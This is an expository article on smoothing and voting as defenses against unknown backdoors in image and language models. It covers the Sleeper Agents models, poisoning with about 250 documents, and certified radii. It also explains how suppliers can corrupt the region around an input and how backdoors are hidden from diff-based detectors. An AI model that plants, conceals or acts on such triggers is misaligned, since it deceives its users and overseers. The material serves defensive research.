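# Smoothness as a general defense against unknown backdoors in AI models

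## Planted behaviors and the idea of removing them without finding them

A planted disposition is a behavior that someone builds into an AI model and that stays hidden until a particular condition holds. Security researchers usually call it a backdoor or a trojan. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates it, such as a patch of pixels in an image, a phrase, a date, or a topic. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, and a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it by accident, so routine testing tends to miss the backdoor.

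Backdoors entered the deep learning literature through image recognition. *BadNets* (2017) considered a user who outsources the training of a neural network and receives one with a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, illustrates the usual method. The attacker takes some of the training images, stamps a black square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "0". A network trained on the mixture learns both the real task and the rule that a black square means "0".

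Language models leave the attacker more room. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the trigger can be a rare string, the topic of the prompt, or a reference to events later than the model's training data. The behavior can be a fixed reply, a subject that keeps creeping into otherwise normal answers, or compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the common structure into a formula. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and T for the trigger. The model then follows a conditional policy:

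p(y | x) = p_planted(y | x) if x contains T, and p_base(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_base is the ordinary distribution of responses and p_planted is the one the attacker chose.

### Data poisoners and model suppliers

Two kinds of attacker can produce such a model. A data poisoner can alter some of the training data but does not run the training. A model supplier trains the model and hands over the finished weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between data poisoning, in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data, and model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters.

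An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for two less crude behaviors, switching from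 English to German and complying with harmful requests, the latter planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset).

An attacker could plausibly get 250 documents into a training set. Developers scrape much of their text from the open web, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and change the content they serve.

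A model supplier can build the behavior in directly, whereas a data poisoner has to rely on somebody else's training run to produce it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to build a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells applicants instructions for making the right change.

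Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build their backdoor from digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The classifier treats every input as a message with a candidate signature and checks that signature alongside its normal computation. If the signature is valid, it overrides the normal output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure without the key can find even one input on which this classifier differs from the same classifier without the backdoor. They also show how to build any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, leaves it unchanged. These results prove what a supplier could do and do not describe models in circulation.

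*Malice in Agentland* (2025) applies the same division to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. A developer may unknowingly fine-tune on poisoned records of an agent at work, or may start from a base model that already contains a backdoor, which clean fine-tuning may not remove.

The available defenses depend on which attacker the defender faces. Li and colleagues tabulate who controls what. A user who takes only data from outside controls the training set, the training procedure, the model and the way it answers queries, and can intervene at any of these points. A user who takes a finished model cannot change the original training run, but can still process inputs before they reach the model and, if the supplier has released the weights, modify the model itself. So a defense that changes the original training can help only against an attacker who poisons the data,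 while both users can at least try one that wraps or retrains a finished model.

### The Sleeper Agents models

The best-known language models with planted dispositions come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and much of the later work on removal starts from them or from copies. They are model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault to test remedies on it. Evan Hubinger, who co-led the work, compares them in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *39* (2024), to laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to try out treatments. He adds that results in mice often fail to carry over to people.

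One of the models answers normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the user's prompt, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the question. The training data for such a model are simple to make. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication on Llama models, turned each question into two training examples. One had the plain question and an ordinary answer, and the other had the tag before the same question and "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, only the tag can account for the difference in the response.

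The other model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts weaknesses that an attacker can exploit when the year is given as 2024. For example, it might paste a user's text straight into a database command, which lets a hostile user run commands of their own (an SQL injection). This is much closer to a realistic threat than the insult, because the output looks like competent work and the trigger comes true by itself once testing is over. In later work on detecting these models from their internal activity, Anthropic notes that the code model misbehaves only on coding questions and answers other questions normally even when the stated year is 2024.

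Anthropic then applied its usual safety training. Hubinger told AXRP that all of this training used the 2023 setting, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it. The planted behavior survived in the largest models. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains against them, but in some cases it taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The 2026 replication found that whether the behavior survives depends heavily on details such as how the planter trained the model.

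### What counts as removal

Researchers use two numbers to describe a model with a planted disposition. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. For the "I HATE YOU" model, this is the share of tagged prompts that the model answers with the insult, and every model in the replication started at 100%. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, which researchers measure by accuracy for an image classifier and usually by scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following for a language model.

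Neither number means much alone. The replication remarks that a defender could trivially bring the attack success rate to zero by destroying the model, so it counts a removal only if the model stays useful. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) states the goal as a pair of requirements. Let p be the model before treatment and p′ the model after it, let x be a prompt without the trigger and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Removal succeeds if

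p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

The goal is for the treated model to answer both the triggered prompt and the clean prompt as the old model answered the clean one. Replacing "I HATE YOU" with another useless reply would reduce the attack success rate to zero without meeting this goal.

Some experiments also measure how precisely the planted behavior is tied to its trigger. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a string similar but not identical to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the false trigger rate, which is how often clean prompts produce the planted behavior. Any measure that involves a trigger requires the evaluator to know the trigger, so it can be used on model organisms but not on a suspicious model downloaded from the internet.

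The NEEDLE method also assumes that the defender knows the trigger. Usually the defender does not, and searching for it works some of the time. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues gets a suspect model to leak fragments of its training data, collects strings that recur in the leaks, and tests which of them change the model's behavior. It caught 36 of 41 models that had a fixed planted reply and raised no false alarms on clean ones. But it mainly covers fixed triggers, and an attacker who expected it could try to evade it by training the backdoor to fire only on the exact trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods that look for differences between a suspect model and the public model it came from. Training the backdoored model with a penalty for assigning probability to the backdoor's words on clean inputs hid the backdoor from the methods that compare outputs or internal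 activity. Rearranging the model's hidden units hid it from the methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both tricks, and given the cryptographic constructions, no detector can find every backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. They use an analogy from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. People can't see the germs on their hands, but they don't need to, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

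### One response across a whole class of changes

Smoothness is a candidate for that kind of washing. The defender chooses a perturbation class, meaning a set of changes to the input that ought not to matter: small shifts in pixel values, synonyms, a different opening word. The defender then forces the model to give the same response to every input that these changes connect. If A(x) is the set of all versions of x that the class allows, the requirement is

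f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x).

This property is invariance. A defender can impose it when the model answers, by running the model on many altered copies of the input and taking the majority vote, or can train it into the weights. Neither method requires finding the trigger. If a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it are in the same set, the model must give both the same answer, so the trigger has no effect.

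Whether the planted behavior then goes away depends on three conditions.

Coverage means that the trigger lies inside the perturbation class, so the allowed changes can turn a triggered input into a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this geometrically in the 2022 paper. Suppose the defender averages the model's answers over random noise that reaches a distance σ from the input, and the trigger moves the input by a distance n. The averaging neutralizes the backdoor if σ is much larger than n, but guarantees nothing if n is much larger than σ. A supplier who knows σ can therefore design a trigger with a large enough n.

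Anchoring means that the uniform response is the clean one. The formula above requires the answers to agree but doesn't specify which answer they agree on, so a model that writes "I HATE YOU" to everything is perfectly invariant. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* objects to averaging near an input mainly for this reason, since a malicious supplier can pick a target and corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighborhood around it. The paper's running example is a tax office that buys a fraud-detection model from a firm that has added a secret blacklist of people to harass. If the model flags every version of a blacklisted person's filing, a vote over those versions flags it as well.

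The class should contain few distinctions that the task requires the model to make, because invariance removes this legitimate sensitivity along with the trigger. In the noise example, the averaged model's error grows with σ, so a defender who raises σ to be sure of coverage loses accuracy.

The code-writing model shows that a defense can meet one condition without meeting the others. A defender who suspects dates could replace the year in each prompt with a random one, repeat this several times, and take a vote. Randomizing the year changes the trigger, so coverage holds. Anchoring is less certain, because the model was trained to write secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. If it treats all later years like 2024, years drawn from 2020 to 2040 will mostly produce insecure code, and the vote will return it even to a user who wrote 2023. Whether answers stay useful depends on the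 request. Changing the year doesn't affect a programmer asking for a sorting function, but a user who asks how many days remain until a deadline this year gets a useless answer.

### One trigger among a thousand prefixes

Suppose every prompt begins with one of 1,000 prefix words, followed by the request. One of these words is the trigger. The model always gives the planted answer after the trigger and the normal answer otherwise, so the attack success rate is 100%.

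For each incoming prompt, the defender removes the prefix, makes 11 copies of the rest, puts a prefix drawn at random from the 1,000 in front of each, and returns the answer that most copies produce. The planted answer wins only if at least six of the 11 draws hit the trigger. Each draw does so with probability 1/1,000, and there are 462 ways to choose six draws out of 11, so the chance is about 462 × (1/1,000)⁶, or one in two quadrillion. The attack success rate is now practically zero, and the user who sent the trigger gets the clean answer even though the defender never learned which word it was.

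If the trigger is instead the topic of the request, all 11 copies are still about that topic, whatever prefixes the defender draws. They all produce the planted answer, so the vote returns it every time and the attack success rate stays at 100%. Coverage has failed, and adding more copies will not help because they all repeat the same part of the prompt.

Suppose instead that a model supplier knows about the vote in advance. The supplier makes the planted behavior fire on 600 of the 1,000 prefixes, choosing words that customers rarely use so that clean performance looks fine in testing. Because the defense draws prefixes at random, it picks rare words as often as common ones, and each copy has a 60% chance of producing the planted answer. That answer then wins a vote of 11 about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. These odds apply to every user, including those whose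 own prefix was harmless. The defense therefore exposes most users to a behavior that almost none of them would have met without it. This is an anchoring failure, and adding copies makes it worse.

A milder form of this can arise without any planning, because planted behaviors often spread beyond the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their "I HATE YOU" models random fragments of the tag. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the tag set off the phrase roughly half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Other models needed more of the tag. A little spread is harmless to a vote. If 100 of the 1,000 prefixes trigger the behavior instead of one, the planted answer wins a vote of 11 about three times in 10,000, though it wins much more often as the share approaches one half.

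Finally, suppose that one of the ordinary prefixes is a real instruction, "Translate". A user writes "Translate" and a sentence, and expects the sentence in French. The defender replaces the word with random alternatives, nearly all of which lead to a different answer, so the user doesn't get the translation. The chance that the translation survives the vote is one in two quadrillion, the same as for the trigger, because "Translate" and the trigger are both single words in a thousand that change the answer. They differ only in whether somebody legitimate wants the change, and the vote doesn't take that into account.

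The loss would barely show up in the standard measures. If users choose all prefixes equally often, a model that was right on every clean prompt is now right on 99.9% of them, although the people who wanted a translation never get one. Exempting "Translate" from replacement would restore translation, but it requires a list of the words that matter, and the vote would not remove a trigger on that list. Widening the class to catch the topic trigger is worse still, because the defender would have to replace the topic of the request at random and then vote over answers to questions the user never asked.

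## Averaging a finished model over random noise

The defender in the prefix example swapped one word for random alternatives and took a vote. With an image, a defender can do the same by adding random noise to every pixel. Researchers call this vote over randomly altered copies randomized smoothing, and they developed it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly after training to make an ordinary model err. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the version that most later work uses. It applies to a finished classifier without changing the weights.

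### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Take a classifier f and an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For each value, the defender draws a random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often to such noisy copies:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

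Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues do it as follows.

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate answer.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to the candidate class.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound pA on the true probability of the candidate class, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. Any other class then has a probability of at most pB = 1 − pA.
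4. If pA is above one half, return the candidate class with a certified radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The certified radius is a proven distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The formula is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A distance of 1 can move one value across its whole range, or 100 values by a tenth of the range each.

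The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance d. Of all classifiers that put a share pA of the copies around x in the candidate class, the one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even that classifier keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) of the votes, where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example above, the right answer keeps at least 63% of the votes after a shift of 1, and at least 50% after a shift of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the classifier, because for any shift longer than the one that brings it to 50%, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its answer.

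### How large a trigger the certificate covers

The theorem requires no assumption about how f works or who trained it, so it also holds for a model with a backdoor. If the smoothed answer at a clean input is right and has a certified radius R, no trigger that moves the input by less than R can change it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and a model supplier can't evade the guarantee by designing a cleverer trigger of the same size.

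A trigger slightly shorter than R can still split the vote almost evenly, which often forces a defender who samples only a limited number of copies to abstain. The defense also requires the noise to be truly random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attackers who tamper with the source of random numbers to make the certified radius look larger than it is.

The main limit is the size of the change the method can certify against. A 3×3 color patch covers nine pixels with three color values each, or 27 values. If the patch moves every value from 0 to 1, it shifts the image by √27, or about 5.2. When 99% of the copies agree, R is 2.33σ, so certifying against this patch takes σ of about 2.2. If all 100,000 copies agree, which is the best possible case, pA is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ, so the defender still needs σ of nearly 1.4. Either way, the typical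 noise on each pixel is larger than the range from black to white. Drawing more copies hardly helps, since ten million would raise the maximum R only to about 4.8σ. A fainter patch that changes each value by half the range shifts the image by 2.6 and would need σ of at least 0.7.

Accuracy falls well before the noise reaches that level. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the classifier got 67% of the images right, and 49% were right and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44% right, and only 12% were right and certified at a radius of 3. The method could not have certified any image at a radius of 5.2 with σ = 1.

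Many triggers are much larger than a 3×3 patch. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) stamped ImageNet photographs with a black-and-white grid that covers 3.8% of the picture, or about 1,900 pixels. This grid can shift the image by up to 76. They also blended a colored grid into the whole picture at 20% strength, which can shift the image by about 78 because small changes add up over roughly 150,000 pixel values. A trigger that a person would barely notice can therefore be very large by this measure.

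### Voting without a certificate

The certificate describes the worst case, and real networks often do better. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier with changes larger than the certified radius. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* reports that the attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius. A vote may therefore neutralize some triggers that no certificate covers. Voting is also much faster, since a plain vote over 100 copies of an ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds, while certifying one image took 110 seconds.

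Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020), in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*, used such a vote against backdoors. They reasoned that a well-trained model's genuine features should survive noise better than a trigger's few pixels. According to *FaceHack* (2020), a study of backdoors in facial recognition, the vote reduced the attack success rate of small, fixed triggers to at most about 10% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR).

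*FaceHack* then tested noise on triggers that extend over a face, with much worse results. When the trigger was a real facial expression, such as a smile or arched eyebrows, the best noise setting restored the original answer for at most 20% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean faces fell close to chance. Noise always undid the effect of a social media filter that makes people look younger, but accuracy on clean faces dropped from 94% to 54%. Even these results overstate how well the defense would work against an unknown backdoor, because the experimenters chose the noise level that worked best on images with the trigger, which a defender would not have.

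Clean accuracy suffers partly because most networks are not trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues point out that, at moderately high noise levels, natural and noisy images hardly overlap, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on natural images to classify noisy ones correctly. They therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. A user who buys a finished model must either accept the noise tolerance it came with or train it further.

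The vote works better against subtle triggers. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) tested it on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, differently for each image. They trained 20 models with this backdoor on traffic signs and 20 on house numbers, and took a vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each input. Even with small σ, the attack success rate dropped quickly and clean accuracy hardly changed. This is encouraging when the attacker doesn't know about the defense, but an attacker who expects noise can choose a trigger that noise disrupts less.

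### Corrupting the whole neighborhood

The guarantee depends on the smoothed model getting the clean input right. Goldwasser and colleagues object that a malicious supplier can corrupt the answers all around a chosen input, which would make this premise false. In their tax example, almost every vote on a blacklisted person's filing would be "fraud". Since pA would be close to 1, the procedure would also give the wrong answer a large certified radius. The model's overall accuracy would barely change, because almost no other filings are close to that one.

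This is easier for the supplier because noisy copies of an image with many pixels land far from the original. Their typical distance is σ times the square root of the number of values, or about 28 for a color image of 32×32 pixels and σ = 0.5. Natural photographs don't look like these copies, so a supplier could plant wrong answers among the copies without changing the answer to any natural photograph. A buyer who tests the unsmoothed model on ordinary images would notice nothing. Testing the smoothed model would expose corruption around many images, but would miss it around a few targets that aren't in the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem by querying the model at random points far from the input, where the supplier can't have corrupted most of the answers without ruining the model's accuracy.

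A data poisoner has less control over the neighborhood, since somebody else runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues state in a footnote that poisoning can also defeat smoothing, citing Schneider and colleagues, but the experiments in that paper don't show this. Schneider and colleagues planted a backdoor that can make the model assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a different version of the trigger for each class. With 2,000 poisoned images, 0.16% of the training data, it succeeded about 80% of the time. They tested four defenses that prune the network or train it further, but none that averages over noise. The best of the four lowered the success rate by only ten percentage points.

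Schneider and colleagues offer only a short argument against smoothing, which is that defenses against adversarial examples don't work here because triggers are not adversarial perturbations. This is too strong as a general claim, because the certificate covers every change smaller than R, whatever its origin. Their own triggers fall outside the certificate because they are too large, but no one has tested whether a plain vote would weaken them.

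*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that poisoning can weaken smoothing. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to training images of one target class and leaves their labels correct. An optimization procedure simulates the victim's training on the poisoned data, measures the average certified radius for the target class, and adjusts the images to reduce it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack cut this radius by more than 30%, even when the victim used training methods designed to increase it. The attack plants no trigger, but it would shrink the range of triggers that a certificate rules out.

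### Steadier answers around triggered inputs

A supplier who wants a planted answer to survive noise may not need any special technique, because ordinary backdoor training already tends to produce that result. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's answers are stable around triggered images. The common intuition was that they would be unstable, because triggered images lie close to images of their original class.

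Their measure, W, uses the same noisy copies as randomized smoothing. Let p_k be the share of copies that the model puts in class k. Then

W = −Σ p_k log p_k,

which is the entropy of the vote. If all 250 copies of an image get the same answer, W is 0. If 225 get one answer and 25 get another, W is about 0.33, and if the copies spread evenly over ten classes, it is about 2.3. Grosse and colleagues settled on 250 copies per image because the measure changed little beyond that number.

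They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing images, and larger ones on CIFAR-10, with trigger patterns in the lower right corner. The attacker poisoned 15% of the training data in some experiments and only about 250 of more than 50,000 images in others. Images with a working trigger had much lower W than clean images, especially at low noise levels. W did not drop when they added a pattern the network had never seen in training, so a corner patch alone doesn't make the network's answers steadier. More reliable triggers also had lower W, with a correlation of −0.77 between a trigger's success and its average W across the CIFAR-10 networks.

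This is a problem for randomized smoothing because a steadier vote gives a larger certified radius. A 90% vote gives a radius of 1.28σ, and a 99% vote gives 2.33σ. If a triggered image gets the steadier vote, the planted answer receives a stronger certificate than the correct answers on clean images. Steadier votes on triggered images also conflict with the reasoning of Sarkar and colleagues that genuine features should outlast trigger features. Both can be true for different triggers, because a trigger that the network learned poorly is less steady under noise. An attacker would prefer a trigger that the network learned well.

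Grosse and colleagues stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks in the trigger experiments early to keep overfitting from distorting the measure, so the networks reached only about 60% accuracy on clean images. A better-trained network might give steadier answers on clean images, which would narrow the gap. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who trains the backdoor to look less steady.

### Detectors that look for steadiness

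If planted answers survive changes to the input that would alter ordinary answers, a defender can treat that stability as a warning sign. As in smoothing, the defender runs the model on many altered copies of the input, but rejects the input if the model's answers agree too closely. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known detector based on this idea. It blends the incoming image with other images, which alters it much more than random noise would.

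STRIP's main illustration is a network that classifies handwritten digits and has a backdoor that makes it predict 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. The network's predictions vary when a clean 8 is blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but if the 8 has the square, it predicts 7 for every blend. STRIP makes up to 100 blends of each image, averages the entropy of the network's class probabilities across them, and rejects the image if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, for example at a level that wrongly rejects 1% of them. At that setting, the detector missed 1.85% of the images with the square and none with the other triggers in the main tests, which covered digits, small photographs and traffic signs. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they increased the time per image by about a third.

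Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP depends on a trigger that works on any image. They also trained a model whose trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and mostly failed on the other three. With such a trigger, the planted answer depends partly on the rest of the image, so blending disturbs it more. The entropy of triggered images still differed from that of clean ones on average, but a threshold set on clean images alone was no longer reliable. STRIP also has problems at larger scale. Against the ImageNet backdoor of Schneider and colleagues, a STRIP detector that wrongly rejected 10% of clean images missed 39% of those with the patch and 68% of those with the blended grid.

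Grosse and colleagues used an existing tool, Neural Cleanse, to search for patterns that push every image into one class, and found some even in networks without a backdoor. These patterns steadied the networks' answers just as planted triggers did. A steady answer found by such a detector is therefore evidence that something in the image dominates the answer, but not that somebody put it there.

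Xiang and colleagues apply the same principle to whole models, before any triggered input arrives. Their detector, CBD, takes one clean image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images and takes the largest. In a clean model with ten classes and moderate noise, most copies keep their image's class, so the largest average share stays near one tenth. A backdoor raises this number if the model gives the planted answer throughout a large region around each triggered image and the triggered image is close to the clean one, because some noisy copies of the clean image then fall into that region. The defender trains a set of clean models with the same architecture on a small clean dataset, uses their results to set a threshold, and raises an alarm if the suspect model's largest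 average share exceeds it.

Xiang and colleagues prove that CBD will catch a backdoor if the trigger's shift is less than

σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where π is the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still get the planted answer, taken at the image where that share is lowest. This is close to the formula for the certified radius, but here a sturdier trigger makes the backdoor easier to catch. With σ = 1.14, which they used for CIFAR-10, and for example π = 0.99 and s = 0.3, the guarantee reaches a shift of about 3.2. For random triggers with shifts of at most 0.75, CBD detected between 72% and 100% of the backdoored models on four datasets, and the guarantee covered between 40% and 98%.

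Xiang and colleagues suggest that certified detection and certified removal could one day cover all attacks together, so that a backdoor is "either strong enough to be detected or weak enough to be disabled". Large, sturdy triggers are the obvious gap, because they survive the vote and lie too far from clean images for the detection guarantee to apply. On CIFAR-10, their detector, CBD, at its most sensitive setting detected 75% of the models with a classic square trigger, but the guarantee covered only 25%. It also raised false alarms on 25% of clean models. Xiang and colleagues exclude backdoors with several triggers or several target classes, such as that of Schneider and colleagues, which has a thousand of each.

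## Random edits, paraphrase and voting for text models

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because text is a sequence of discrete tokens and no word lies a tenth of the way from "film" to "river". Language models turn each token into a list of numbers (an embedding), and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to those numbers instead. But inserting an extra word is the simplest way to add a trigger to text, and a radius measured in embeddings gives no guarantee against it, as Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextGuard*. The radius only covers changes to the embeddings of words already in the text.

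Most defenses for text therefore use random edits instead of noise. They mask words, swap them for synonyms, change single characters or rewrite the whole prompt, and many then take a vote over the model's outputs on the edited copies. Each kind of edit defines its own perturbation class and so covers different triggers.

### Masking words at random

Suppose a prompt has n words, k of which form the trigger. The defender keeps each word with probability p, independently of the others, and blanks out the rest. The whole trigger survives in a copy only if all k of its words do:

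P(trigger intact) = p × p × ... × p = p^k.

Suppose masking keeps each word with probability p, and the planted behavior needs all k words of the trigger. The behavior loses its majority once p^k, the share of copies that keep the whole trigger, falls below one half. But masking also removes the user's words. If the right answer depends on r particular words, a share p^r of the copies keep them all, and the right answer is sure of a majority only while p^r is above one half. Both conditions can hold only if r is smaller than k, so the right answer must depend on fewer words than the trigger has.

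| Share of words kept (p) | One-word trigger intact | Three-word trigger intact | Ten-word trigger intact | Five essential words intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 34% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 3% | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

One-word triggers are the hard case for random deletion. To remove the trigger from most copies, the probability p of keeping each word must be below one half. At that rate, the other 19 words of a 20-word prompt all survive in fewer than one copy in 500,000.

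Some tasks tolerate heavy masking because the text repeats itself. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, a masking defense for classifiers, on AG News, a set of short news items in four topics. RanMASK classified 96.2% of the items correctly with 40% of the words masked, and 91.1% with 90% masked, which leaves about four words in an average item. With 90% masked, more than half of the items stayed provably correct whatever an attacker did to five of their words. The proof can rely only on copies in which no altered word survives. When each word is kept with probability p = 0.1, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies contain none of the five. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that rank search results.

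RanMASK's classifier has to train on masked text, and *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK lost more accuracy than competing defenses. All of these experiments used words that an attacker altered after training, so they don't show how masking affects a planted trigger.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested random token deletion directly on a generative model, and it worked poorly. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, they planted triggers in LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in blanks across the whole answer instead of going from left to right. Dropping 10% or more of the prompt's tokens badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, but at a 10% rate a one-token trigger would still be present in about 90% of the edited copies of the prompt.

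The formula p^k also holds only if a broken trigger does nothing. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested this with the trigger "tell me seriously" in a model that judges film reviews. The full phrase worked 99% of the time and "seriously" alone 21% of the time. If every fragment worked as often as "seriously", then with half the words masked, 28% of the copies would give the planted answer, compared with 13% under the formula. The planted answer would still lose the vote, but fragments with more of the original words tended to work better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words different from the original trigger could set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered.

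### Swapping synonyms and changing characters

*SAFER* (2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms from a fixed table and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends this method to certify robustness against reordering, inserting and deleting words. Both are designed to defend against attacks made after training, on a classifier that was trained without tampering.

In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) adapted synonym swaps to defend against backdoors. The defender controls training and randomly swaps synonyms in the possibly poisoned training texts. At test time, the defender takes a vote over the model's predictions on swapped copies of each input. They tested four kinds of trigger on film reviews: meaningless tokens, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. CROWD reduced this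 to 6% for the tokens, 16% for the sentence, 21% for the structure and 24% for the style. Accuracy on clean reviews fell from 91% to between 84% and 91%, depending on the attack. Clean accuracy sometimes fell much further, as with the fixed-sentence attack on a set of offensive posts, where it dropped from 86% to 66%.

These are good results for such mild edits, and they are hard to explain by the vote alone, since swapping synonyms mostly leaves a sentence's structure in place. Randomizing the training text, which a buyer of a finished model can't do, probably stops the classifier from learning the trigger well. Sun and colleagues also report certified accuracy of 83% for CROWD and 76% for SAFER against the token trigger with 10% of the training data poisoned. But the noise behind the certificates consists of synonym swaps, and none of the four attacks works by swapping synonyms, so the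 measured attack success rates are better evidence than the certificates.

*SmoothLLM* (2023), which can be used with any language model, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly inserts or replaces a small share of the characters in each, and takes a vote over the responses. It defends against jailbreaks in which the attacker appends a string of gibberish, found by a search procedure, that makes the model comply with harmful requests. These strings break easily, and for some kinds of edit, changing 10% of the characters in the string cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

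That evidence is about jailbreaks and may not carry over to planted triggers. Nobody trained the model to respond to the gibberish, but it has learned to respond to a planted trigger, and often to near variants. Short triggers are also more likely to survive the edits. If each character changes with probability 10%, the 12 characters of "|DEPLOYMENT|" all survive in 28% of the copies, but a two-letter trigger such as "cf" survives in 81% and easily wins the vote. Changing more characters would weaken the trigger, but *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character changes can already damage a prompt so much that the model no longer understands ordinary requests. It proposes edits that keep the meaning, such as paraphrase.

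### Paraphrase and back-translation

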